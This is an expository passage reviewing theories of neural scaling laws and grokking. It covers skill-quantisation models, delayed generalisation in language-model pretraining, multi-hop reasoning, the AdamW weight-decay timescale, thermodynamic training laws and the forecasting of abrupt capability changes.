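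The Geometry model gives each skill a direction in parameter space. The distance the parameters have moved along direction i is the skill level sᵢ, which starts at 0 and has a target of 1. The loss is the sum of fᵢ(1 − sᵢ)² over all skills, where fᵢ is the frequency of skill i. The model keeps the training rule but leaves out the architecture and the content of the data. With ordinary gradient descent, a rare skill takes time proportional to 1/fᵢ to learn. Signed gradient descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. When two skills need opposite changes to a parameter, the frequent skill almost always determines the sign. The rare skill therefore makes little progress until the frequent one is nearly complete, but then improves at full speed. It finishes in about twice the time the frequent skill took, however rare it is. Adam's behaviour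 lies between those of ordinary and signed gradient descent.

The Resource model replaces the directions with a limited resource that the skills share in proportion to their gradients. With uᵢ = 1 − sᵢ for the unlearned part of skill i,

duᵢ/dt = −η′fᵢuᵢ/(Σfⱼuⱼ + N₀).

Here η′ is an effective learning rate and N₀ represents resources wasted on noise. All skills share the same denominator, so uᵢ^(1/fᵢ) is equal across skills at any moment. When a frequent skill is 99% learned, a skill one-tenth as frequent is 37% learned, and a skill one-hundredth as frequent is only 5% learned. Skills are therefore learned in a clear sequence only if their frequencies are very unequal. Ordinary gradient descent passes through the same combinations of skill levels, but it lacks the shrinking denominator that speeds up the later skills.

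The Domino model assumes the extreme case of no waste and hugely unequal frequencies. The network then learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time.

| Model | What it includes | Time to learn the nth skill |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | frequencies | proportional to 1/fₙ, or n^(α+1) |
| Geometry | frequencies, directions, training rule | depends on the training rule |
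| Resource | frequencies, sharing, waste | about (cn + N₀/fₙ)/η′ |
| Domino | order only | proportional to n |

Applying Liu and colleagues' exact solution to a long list of skills with power-law frequencies gives the Resource entry, in which c depends only on α. When there is little waste, its first term dominates and the time is proportional to n, as in the Domino model. For skills rare enough that N₀/fₙ is the larger term, the time follows the quantisation model's law. The excess loss falls with training steps as S^(−α) in the first case and S^(−α/(α+1)) in the second. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 500 parity tasks, the best settings of Adam tended to give exponents between the two.

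Published fits for Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models, do not settle whether the quantisation model or the Domino model is more accurate. The fitted exponent for parameters is about 0.34. Given that value, the quantisation model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original fit gave a data exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis gave 0.37.

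Both models have a problem if skills are distributed like words, where the kth most common has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In that case α is zero, so extra parameters should not help. A simulation of the Geometry model with this distribution and more skills than parameters gave an exponent of 0.34, which matches Chinchilla's. But the simulation had only 1,000 skills, and nobody has shown that skill frequencies follow the same distribution as word frequencies.

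### Changes to training

Based on the models, Liu and colleagues tried several changes to training. On addition modulo 59, with 80% of the pairs used for training and no weight decay, signed gradient descent reached about 90% test accuracy, while Adam stayed near zero. With weight decay of λ = 0.03, signed gradient descent generalised sooner than Adam. They suspect that Adam's steps stay too small because past gradients affect them for a long time, but they did not test this separately.

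They also trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, with extra weight on high-loss tokens, assuming these involve rare skills. Using the extra weight for only the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps worked best. Keeping it longer reduced the benefit or slowed training, perhaps because some high-loss tokens are simply unpredictable.

Their third suggestion was to give each skill its own parameters, so that skills no longer compete. In the Domino model, this changes the time to learn n skills from being proportional to n to being proportional to √n. They tested it on a network that had to square two numbers, the second of which was zero 99% of the time. An ordinary network took at least twice as long to learn the second square as the first in almost all of 100 runs. When they split the network in two, it usually learned both at about the same time. Splitting a network this way requires knowing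 the skills in advance, which is rarely possible for language.

None of the three models describes overfitting. They can explain the order in which a network learns skills, but not a delay between memorising and generalising.

### When skills depend on each other

*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes the assumption that subtasks are independent as a main limitation of the quantisation model. Liu and colleagues showed that subtasks can depend on each other by training a network on three equally frequent parity tasks. The first used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. The network began to learn the third task just after finishing the other two. When the third task used four unrelated bits instead, the network learned it much later.

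Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) extended the theory to such cases in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They estimate that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/f, where κ measures how hard the skill is, given what the network has already learned. In one experiment, each answer combined a parity specific to the task with a parity shared by all tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. The task-specific parity alone determines the answer half the time, and otherwise leaves 0 and 1 equally likely, so a network that has learned only that parity should have an average loss of exactly half a bit. The loss on one task plateaued near that value, then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

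They also showed that the data can change the order of learning. When a composite task was only slightly more common than the simpler task it built on, networks learned the simpler one first. When it was five times as common, they mostly learned the composite task first.

Their scaling tests support the derivation, at least on artificial data. When they set the frequencies to follow a power law, the exponents for parameters were within 6% of the predictions for three values of α. The exponents for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler setting in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. They proved that abrupt transitions at different times add up to a smooth power law in two-layer networks.

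Another weakness of the original model is that it treats parameters and data as separate limits. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines them in one formula for the number of skills a language model can learn, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

### Scaling laws without discrete skills

These results show that discrete skills can produce scaling laws, but not that scaling laws require them. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a graph of about 8,000 points joined by random links. Every step from one point to a neighbour is equally common, so the data contain no power law. The loss still fell as a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data, with exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75 respectively. If each step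 were a skill that took the same number of examples to learn, the quantisation model would predict a sudden drop in loss at one dataset size.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose a geometric explanation. A language model represents more than 50,000 tokens with vectors of at most a few thousand numbers, so the vectors have to overlap. If they are spread out evenly, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the model's width, the length of each vector. The resulting error is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. In their toy model, this held for many frequency distributions, as long as frequencies fell no faster than about k^(−1.5). When they used strong weight decay to prevent overlap, the model represented only the most frequent features, and the exponent was close to α, as in the quantisation model.

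In four families of language models, the overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This supports the geometric account. However, larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the theory does not quantify the effect of depth.

For data, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from measurements of text. The correlation between two tokens r places apart falls as r^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to 1/√D, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token that remains after seeing the previous r tokens approaches its minimum as r^(−γ). Together, these give an excess loss proportional to

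D^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141. The learning curves of trained transformers matched both predictions within the uncertainties. This is stricter than any test the quantisation model has passed on language, because Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponent without fitting it to the scaling curve. They used trained networks to estimate γ, but different architectures gave consistent values. The test covers distances of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than the contexts large language models use.

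### Experiments that could decide between them

Researchers could test the quantisation model against the overlap account by changing the frequencies of skills while keeping the skills the same. If the frequencies went from k^(−1.1) to k^(−1.5), the quantisation model predicts that the exponent for parameters would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, while the overlap account predicts that the exponent for width would stay near 1. Researchers could run this experiment on artificial text, where they know which skill each example needs.

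Testing whether skills are discrete requires many training runs at each model size. Near the size at which a discrete skill appears, some of the trained models should have the skill and others should lack it, so their losses would form two groups. If learning were gradual, most of the models would have similar, intermediate losses. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found two groups in several tasks, including multiple-choice questions and grammar. The share of successful runs changed continuously with size, so a jump in performance between single runs at two sizes can be partly due to chance.

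Individual loss curves are less conclusive. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the loss on a single token typically drops at one stage of training, which varies widely between tokens. However, the curves shown were chosen for their strong signal, and an S-shaped fit gives a transition time for almost any falling curve. Even a real drop in loss need not mean that the skill formed abruptly. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up internal features before they suddenly mastered the task.

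## What carries over to realistic networks

If a language model learns many small skills at different times, as the quantisation model assumes, some of those skills might form the way modular addition does in a small network. Whether they do involves three questions that need separate answers: whether delayed generalisation occurs in realistic training, whether any such delay has the same cause as in arithmetic networks, and whether any formula from the small networks gives the right number for a large one. For example, *Omnigrok* produced delays on images and text, but other researchers dispute its explanation of them.

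### Why a single pass over the data matters

A network that groks modular addition trains on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times. A language model usually trains in roughly one pass over its text, so it processes most passages only once. The first time it processes a passage, the loss measures generalisation, because the model has not yet trained on that passage. It therefore has no fixed training set that it could fit early and generalise from only later.

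The model is also too small to memorise its training text. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how many random answers small transformers could store, and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) report in *Power Lines* that training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Even if each token contained only one bit of unpredictable information, the text would contain about 25 times as much information as a model with the capacity Song and Ye measured could store.

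Capacity alone doesn't decide whether a network groks, however. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for division modulo p. They also measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equal number of random answers. The memorisation time, in passes through the data, was roughly

12e^(11.1f),

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers take up. This gives about 3,100 passes at f = 0.5 and 37 at f = 0.1. Small networks had enough capacity to memorise the table but learned the division rule sooner, so they generalised without a delay. Larger networks memorised first and then grokked. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the smallest size at which all ten runs grokked, though with a consistent offset. The formula holds for f between 0.018 and 0.513, far below the value for a language model trained on fresh text.

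Developers may train on the same data more often as they run out of new text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this makes grokking relevant, because longer training on the same data might eventually produce a general solution. But the survey extrapolates from small algorithmic tasks.

### Delays during language-model pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. They examined ten checkpoints from the model's nearly single-pass training. In each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and scientific knowledge), they sampled 10,000 pieces of training text and counted a piece as memorised once its loss stayed low and close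 to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on standard benchmark questions.

Li and colleagues found no moment at which the whole model grokked. Different pieces of text reached a low loss at different times. But when they paired groups of training text with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the text had levelled off. The delay was longer for text that the model learned later. They call this local grokking.

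Their method partly builds in this result, because each group consists of questions that became reliably correct at the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump there. Similarity between a text and a question also doesn't show that learning the text led the model to answer the question. A low loss on a training passage need not mean the model memorised it, since, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model may predict a passage accurately before seeing it.

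Li and colleagues also proposed measures that need no test set. For each passage, they recorded which experts it activated from layer to layer, and counted the edits needed to turn one passage's sequence of experts into another's. This distance rose while the model was learning the passages, then fell even though the loss on them hardly changed, so the passages came to share more of their computation. The distance's correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas, while training loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy. But they computed the correlations from at most ten checkpoints, leaving out those from before accuracy began its sustained rise. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly.

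Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. They then tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, which might contain "this sketches" instead of "this sketch". They divided the test sentences by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

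For five grammatical rules, the models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on phrases that appeared in the training text than on phrases that did not. In most runs, this lag was significantly longer than when the phrases were split at random into groups of the same sizes. This result is closer to the original experiment than Li and colleagues' result is, because it compares seen with unseen examples. However, the models never reached near-perfect accuracy on one group while failing on the other. The five rules were also selected from 67 sets of sentences, most of which the models learned too early or not well enough.

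Word frequency may also explain the lag. A phrase that occurs in the training text probably consists of more common words than one that doesn't, and the random splits don't control for this. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as seen if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had started to get it right. They could separate the two explanations by deleting chosen phrases from the text and training again.

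A third study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), reports a sudden change rather than a delay. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter network to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Between training passes 230 and 250, the statistics of the words it produced changed, although the loss curves looked normal. Around that time, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5.

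Their main measure is much weaker evidence. They cut the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio fell from about 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones, which they interpret as a reorganisation of the model's vocabulary. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones, so any improvement in spelling, however gradual, produces the same pattern. Hong and Hong also used only one model size, so they could not check whether the change becomes sharper in larger models.

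### Reasoning in two steps

The clearest delays outside arithmetic occur when researchers train a network repeatedly on a fixed set of facts. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to combine the fact that John Lennon performed *Imagine* with the fact that he married Yoko Ono. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) built an artificial version of this task with 2,000 entities, 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step facts for training. The networks had to answer without writing down the intermediate step. Some test questions combined facts that had appeared in other combinations during training, while harder ones combined facts that had appeared only on their own.

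One network ran its input through the same four layers four times. It fitted the training questions after roughly 100 passes through the data, and later learned to answer the easier test questions. It began to answer the harder ones only after many more passes, when it was nearly perfect on the easier ones. An ordinary eight-layer transformer learned to answer the easier questions but never the harder ones, however long it trained.

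This failure occurs because ordinary transformers look up the first fact in their early layers and the second in their later ones. If a fact never served as a second step in training, nothing in training caused the network to store it in the later layers. Reusing the same layers for both steps makes every fact available at each. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) confirms that a fact's position matters, since its models failed on facts that had never been a second step, even those they had often used as a first step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also traces the failure to the upper layers and reports that reusing layers helps with real-world text.

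Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, while the number of layers needed grows linearly. Making models larger may not be enough to solve the problem, since *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites evidence that the drop in accuracy from one-step to two-step questions persists in larger language models.

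Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce grokking with facts from Wikipedia. Their dataset had only one inferred fact for every two single facts, and a network trained on it showed no late improvement. They used a language model to write more facts and questions, which raised the number of inferred facts per single fact to 8 for comparison questions and 6.25 for questions that chain facts together. They then trained an eight-layer transformer for up to 300,000 steps.

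On comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, accuracy for unfamiliar combinations rose from 59% to 96%. On chained questions, it reached 93% for familiar combinations but only 7% for unfamiliar ones. The extra data helped much less when the facts came in full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements. So delayed generalisation occurs with real facts, but in this case only after the researchers had made the data short and regular, with many examples of each rule, like an arithmetic table.

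### Where the mechanisms stop applying

Large language models use layer normalisation or something similar, which weakens the norm's role in the weight-norm theory. If a network's output stays the same when all its weights shrink by a common factor, the norm cannot determine what the network computes. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) proved that for such a network, AdamW's training path depends on the learning rate η and weight decay λ only through their product and the size of the first step relative to the initial weights, apart from a technical constant.

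Weight decay still matters, because it controls how quickly the weights change direction. In a network of this kind the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so each update makes the weights slightly longer. The norm w settles where this growth balances the shrinkage. For independent updates of length ηu, the balance is

η²u² = 2ηλw²,

and each step turns the weights by an angle of about ηu/w = √(2ηλ). After about 1/(ηλ) such steps, the overlap between the old and new directions has fallen by a factor of e. The weight-norm theory gives the same timescale, but there the weights shrink, whereas here they rotate. An experiment that finds a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) therefore can't tell us which of the two happened. Real transformers are only partly of this kind, because their final output weights come after the last normalisation.

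The weight-norm formula neglects the gradient after memorisation, but Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so even a tiny gradient can cause a normal-sized step. This may be one reason Truong and colleagues had to measure the rate of shrinkage separately for each architecture.

Many words in natural text are unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the loss never approaches zero. When every batch contains fresh text, the errors keep driving changes in the hidden layers. By contrast, in the theories of Tian and of Pracher and colleagues, features form slowly because only the small error left by weight decay still drives them. Single-pass training lacks this cause of delay, although randomness in the text could slow the learning of rare skills in other ways.

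Wrong labels in a fixed training set are a different problem, because a network can memorise them if it trains on them often enough. Abramov and colleagues report that even false generated facts could improve generalisation, which they attribute to the network being forced to rely on the relations between facts. This can work only if the false facts follow the same relations as the true ones, because random errors would give the network no rule to learn.

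Theories of a single hidden layer describe which features a neuron learns. In deeper networks, success at two-step reasoning also depends on which layer stores a fact. Ordinary transformers failed at this kind of reasoning because of where they stored facts, a factor that none of the arithmetic theories includes.

The hardest problem is that nobody can write down the correct solution for most realistic tasks. Researchers knew which frequencies to look for in modular addition, but for grammar they have to choose indirect measures, and it is not obvious whether these should rise or fall as the network generalises. In the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on modular addition, the embeddings used fewer directions once the network had generalised. Muckatira and colleagues compared the internal states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that the differences spread over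 more directions after generalisation. These results don't conflict, because they measure different quantities, but someone who expected generalisation to make representations simpler would have misread the second.

### The AdamW timescale at scale

Of all the formulas in theories of grokking, 1/(ηλ) has had the largest tests on language models. Wang and Aitchison derived it directly from AdamW's update rule. At any moment, the weights are a weighted sum of past updates, in which an update from s steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−s/τ), with

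τ = 1/(ηλ) steps.

They proposed measuring τ in passes through the dataset, which gives B/(ηλn) for n training examples and a batch size of B. The best value in these units stayed roughly constant when they trained two kinds of image network on between 80,000 and 1.28 million small images, and a language model with 124 million parameters on a quarter, a half and all of a collection of web text. If the best value is constant, developers should make λ inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

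Bergsma and colleagues tested this with hundreds of language models trained in a single pass. They expressed the timescale as a fraction of the whole run, B/(ηλD), where D is the number of tokens. For a fixed model and dataset, the best λ was proportional to the batch size over a wide range, as Wang and Aitchison's theory implies. But the best fraction was not constant. It fell with the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, roughly as

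(D/N)^(−0.52).

The fit was close (R² = 0.975), and it held for four settings that Bergsma and colleagues had not used to make it. One was a model with 3.3 billion parameters, which took 1,000 times as much computation to train as a small model with a similar number of tokens per parameter.

The table applies the rule to a model trained with η = 0.001, assuming the best fraction is 1 at one token per parameter, as in their fit. The second row uses ten times as much text with the same batch size.

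| Tokens per parameter | Steps | Best timescale as a share of the run | Best timescale in steps | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 21% | 10,500 | 0.095 |
| 200 | 500,000 | 6.4% | 32,000 | 0.031 |

A constant share would have given λ = 0.0095 in the second row. The disagreement with Wang and Aitchison may be smaller than it looks. They varied the amount of text only fourfold, so the power law predicts a twofold change in the best timescale, and they tested values of λ a factor of two apart. They also trained for about four passes over the data instead of one. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which fine-tuned small models to find relevant documents, also found a roughly constant timescale relative to the number of distinct examples.

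The timescale also matters when networks are made wider. A common rule sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to network width, which lengthens the timescale if λ stays fixed. Wang and Aitchison found that the rule stops working during longer training unless λ rises to compensate. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) cites other studies with the same result. According to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), the timescale also largely determines how strongly text from each stage of training influences the final model.

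These studies predict which λ gives the lowest final loss, not when a model will generalise, and they derive the timescale from the optimiser without assuming anything about memorisation. They therefore don't test a theory of grokking. Weight decay also has a much smaller effect in them than in arithmetic networks, where it can determine whether a network generalises within any practical time. For a model with 111 million parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805 by tuning λ. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant advantage from using weight decay in runs of one billion tokens.

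A single fixed timescale may not be the best choice. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) varied both weight decay and momentum during training. This improved compute efficiency by up to 40% over a well-tuned AdamW in models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Varying the weight decay alone also helped. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) used Bergsma and colleagues' exponent to set weight decay for runs of different lengths, but warns that nobody has shown the resulting rule to be the best.

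### Thermodynamic laws of training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, applied the physicist's method to a language model directly, without going through grokking. They picture the loss as a river valley. The weights drift slowly along the river, while noise from the training batches makes them bounce between the steep sides. Their toy loss is

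ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²,

where y is the position along the river, x is the distance from the valley floor, and a is the steepness of the sides. With gradient noise of size σ, each step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηa)x − ησξ, where ξ is a random number with variance 1. The bouncing settles when its variance V satisfies

V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²σ².

For small ηa this gives V ≈ ησ²/(2a), so the bouncing adds an average of ½aV = ησ²/4 to the loss, regardless of the steepness a. Similarly, by the equipartition theorem in physics, every vibration in a warm solid has the same average energy, however stiff the bonds. The learning rate η corresponds to the temperature. For an Adam-like optimiser, the added loss is proportional to σ instead of σ², but still proportional to η.

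Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They trained it for 10,000 steps and lowered the learning rate over the last 1,000 from 0.0006 to various final values. Except at small final values, the loss followed

3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate),

so finishing at 0.0001 instead of 0.0006 reduced it by about 0.055. The theory predicts the straight line, but the intercept and the slope come from the fit. From the slope, Liu and colleagues infer that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the parameters, are steep. They have no separate count to compare this with. The lowest loss occurred at a final learning rate of about 0.00005. Below that it rose again, which they explain by the learning rate falling too fast for the bouncing to die down.

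They also calculated the fastest way to remove the added loss. After a long stretch at a constant rate η, the learning rate should drop to half at once and then follow

(η/2)/(1 + t/h), with h = 2/(aη).

A simulation with 10,000 equally steep directions confirmed this. In a real network, steepness varies across directions, so no single h suits them all. Liu and colleagues note that schedules of roughly this shape had already outperformed the usual ones in other studies of language models, but their own GPT-2 runs used a conventional cosine schedule.

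Another experiment compared constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, each followed by the same final rate. The loss depended mainly on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, as expected if that sum measures progress along the river. All these tests used one small model early in training. The theory also leaves out momentum and weight decay, so it cannot yet be combined with the AdamW timescale.

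The theory is useful to anyone watching for sudden changes during training, though it does not address generalisation. When developers lower the learning rate near the end of a run, the loss can drop quickly because the noise decreases, so the drop alone is not a sign of a new skill.

### Methods that speed up grokking

Researchers have found many ways to shorten the delay in arithmetic networks. *Discovering 108 tricks to accelerate grokking* (Liu, June 2026) describes an AI agent that monitored more than 100 quantities during training, looked for the ones related to generalisation, and proposed and tested changes based on them. All 108 tricks come from grokking experiments, and Liu names other training tasks as the next step. The essay doesn't give the size of the speed-ups or the number of repeated runs, and delays vary so much between runs that a few lucky ones can make a useless trick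 look effective.

Other methods also lack strong evidence outside toy tasks. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) cites two methods from 2025, GrokAlign and a technique that transfers embeddings from a weaker model. Abramov and colleagues mention that Grokfast, which amplifies slowly changing gradients, could reduce the compute needed for their long runs, but they leave this for future work.

Weight decay is the only accelerator that researchers have measured thoroughly in both settings. It strongly affects grokking, but tuning it barely improved Bergsma and colleagues' 111-million-parameter model. Abramov and colleagues clearly improved multi-step reasoning by adding inferred facts to the data, and Kohli and colleagues did so by reusing layers. Both changes supplied something the network needed to generalise, which longer training alone could not replace.

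### Foreseeing abrupt changes in large models

This work has already produced a successful forecast, which is the best argument for using it to anticipate sudden changes. Song and Ye fitted curves to memorisation and generalisation times for moduli up to 139, and extrapolated them to predict that above a modulus of about 168, no network size would grok in every run. At 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked in every run. Developers would like to predict qualitative changes in large models in the same way, from measurements on smaller problems.

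Developers also need a better measure than the overall loss to track individual abilities. In Muckatira and colleagues' models, the loss fell smoothly while individual grammatical abilities improved at different times. If internal structure builds up before an ability appears, as it often does in arithmetic networks, internal measures could give early warning. Li and colleagues' measures take little enough compute to use throughout training.

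None of these studies predicted when a language model would acquire an ability. Li and colleagues could see the whole training run when they chose their measures, and Muckatira and colleagues selected rules that their models eventually learned. Song and Ye needed ten runs for every combination of size and modulus, while a developer usually trains a large model once. They also forecast whether networks would grok consistently, not when a particular run would improve.

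Internal signs of an ability can also appear without the ability following. In Kohli and colleagues' ordinary transformer, the researchers could read the correct intermediate answer (the equivalent of "John Lennon" in the example above) from the network's internal activity on the harder questions. Someone monitoring that signal would have expected the final answers to improve soon, but they never did. Forecasting an ability therefore requires knowing every component it depends on, and nobody knows this for most abilities of large models.
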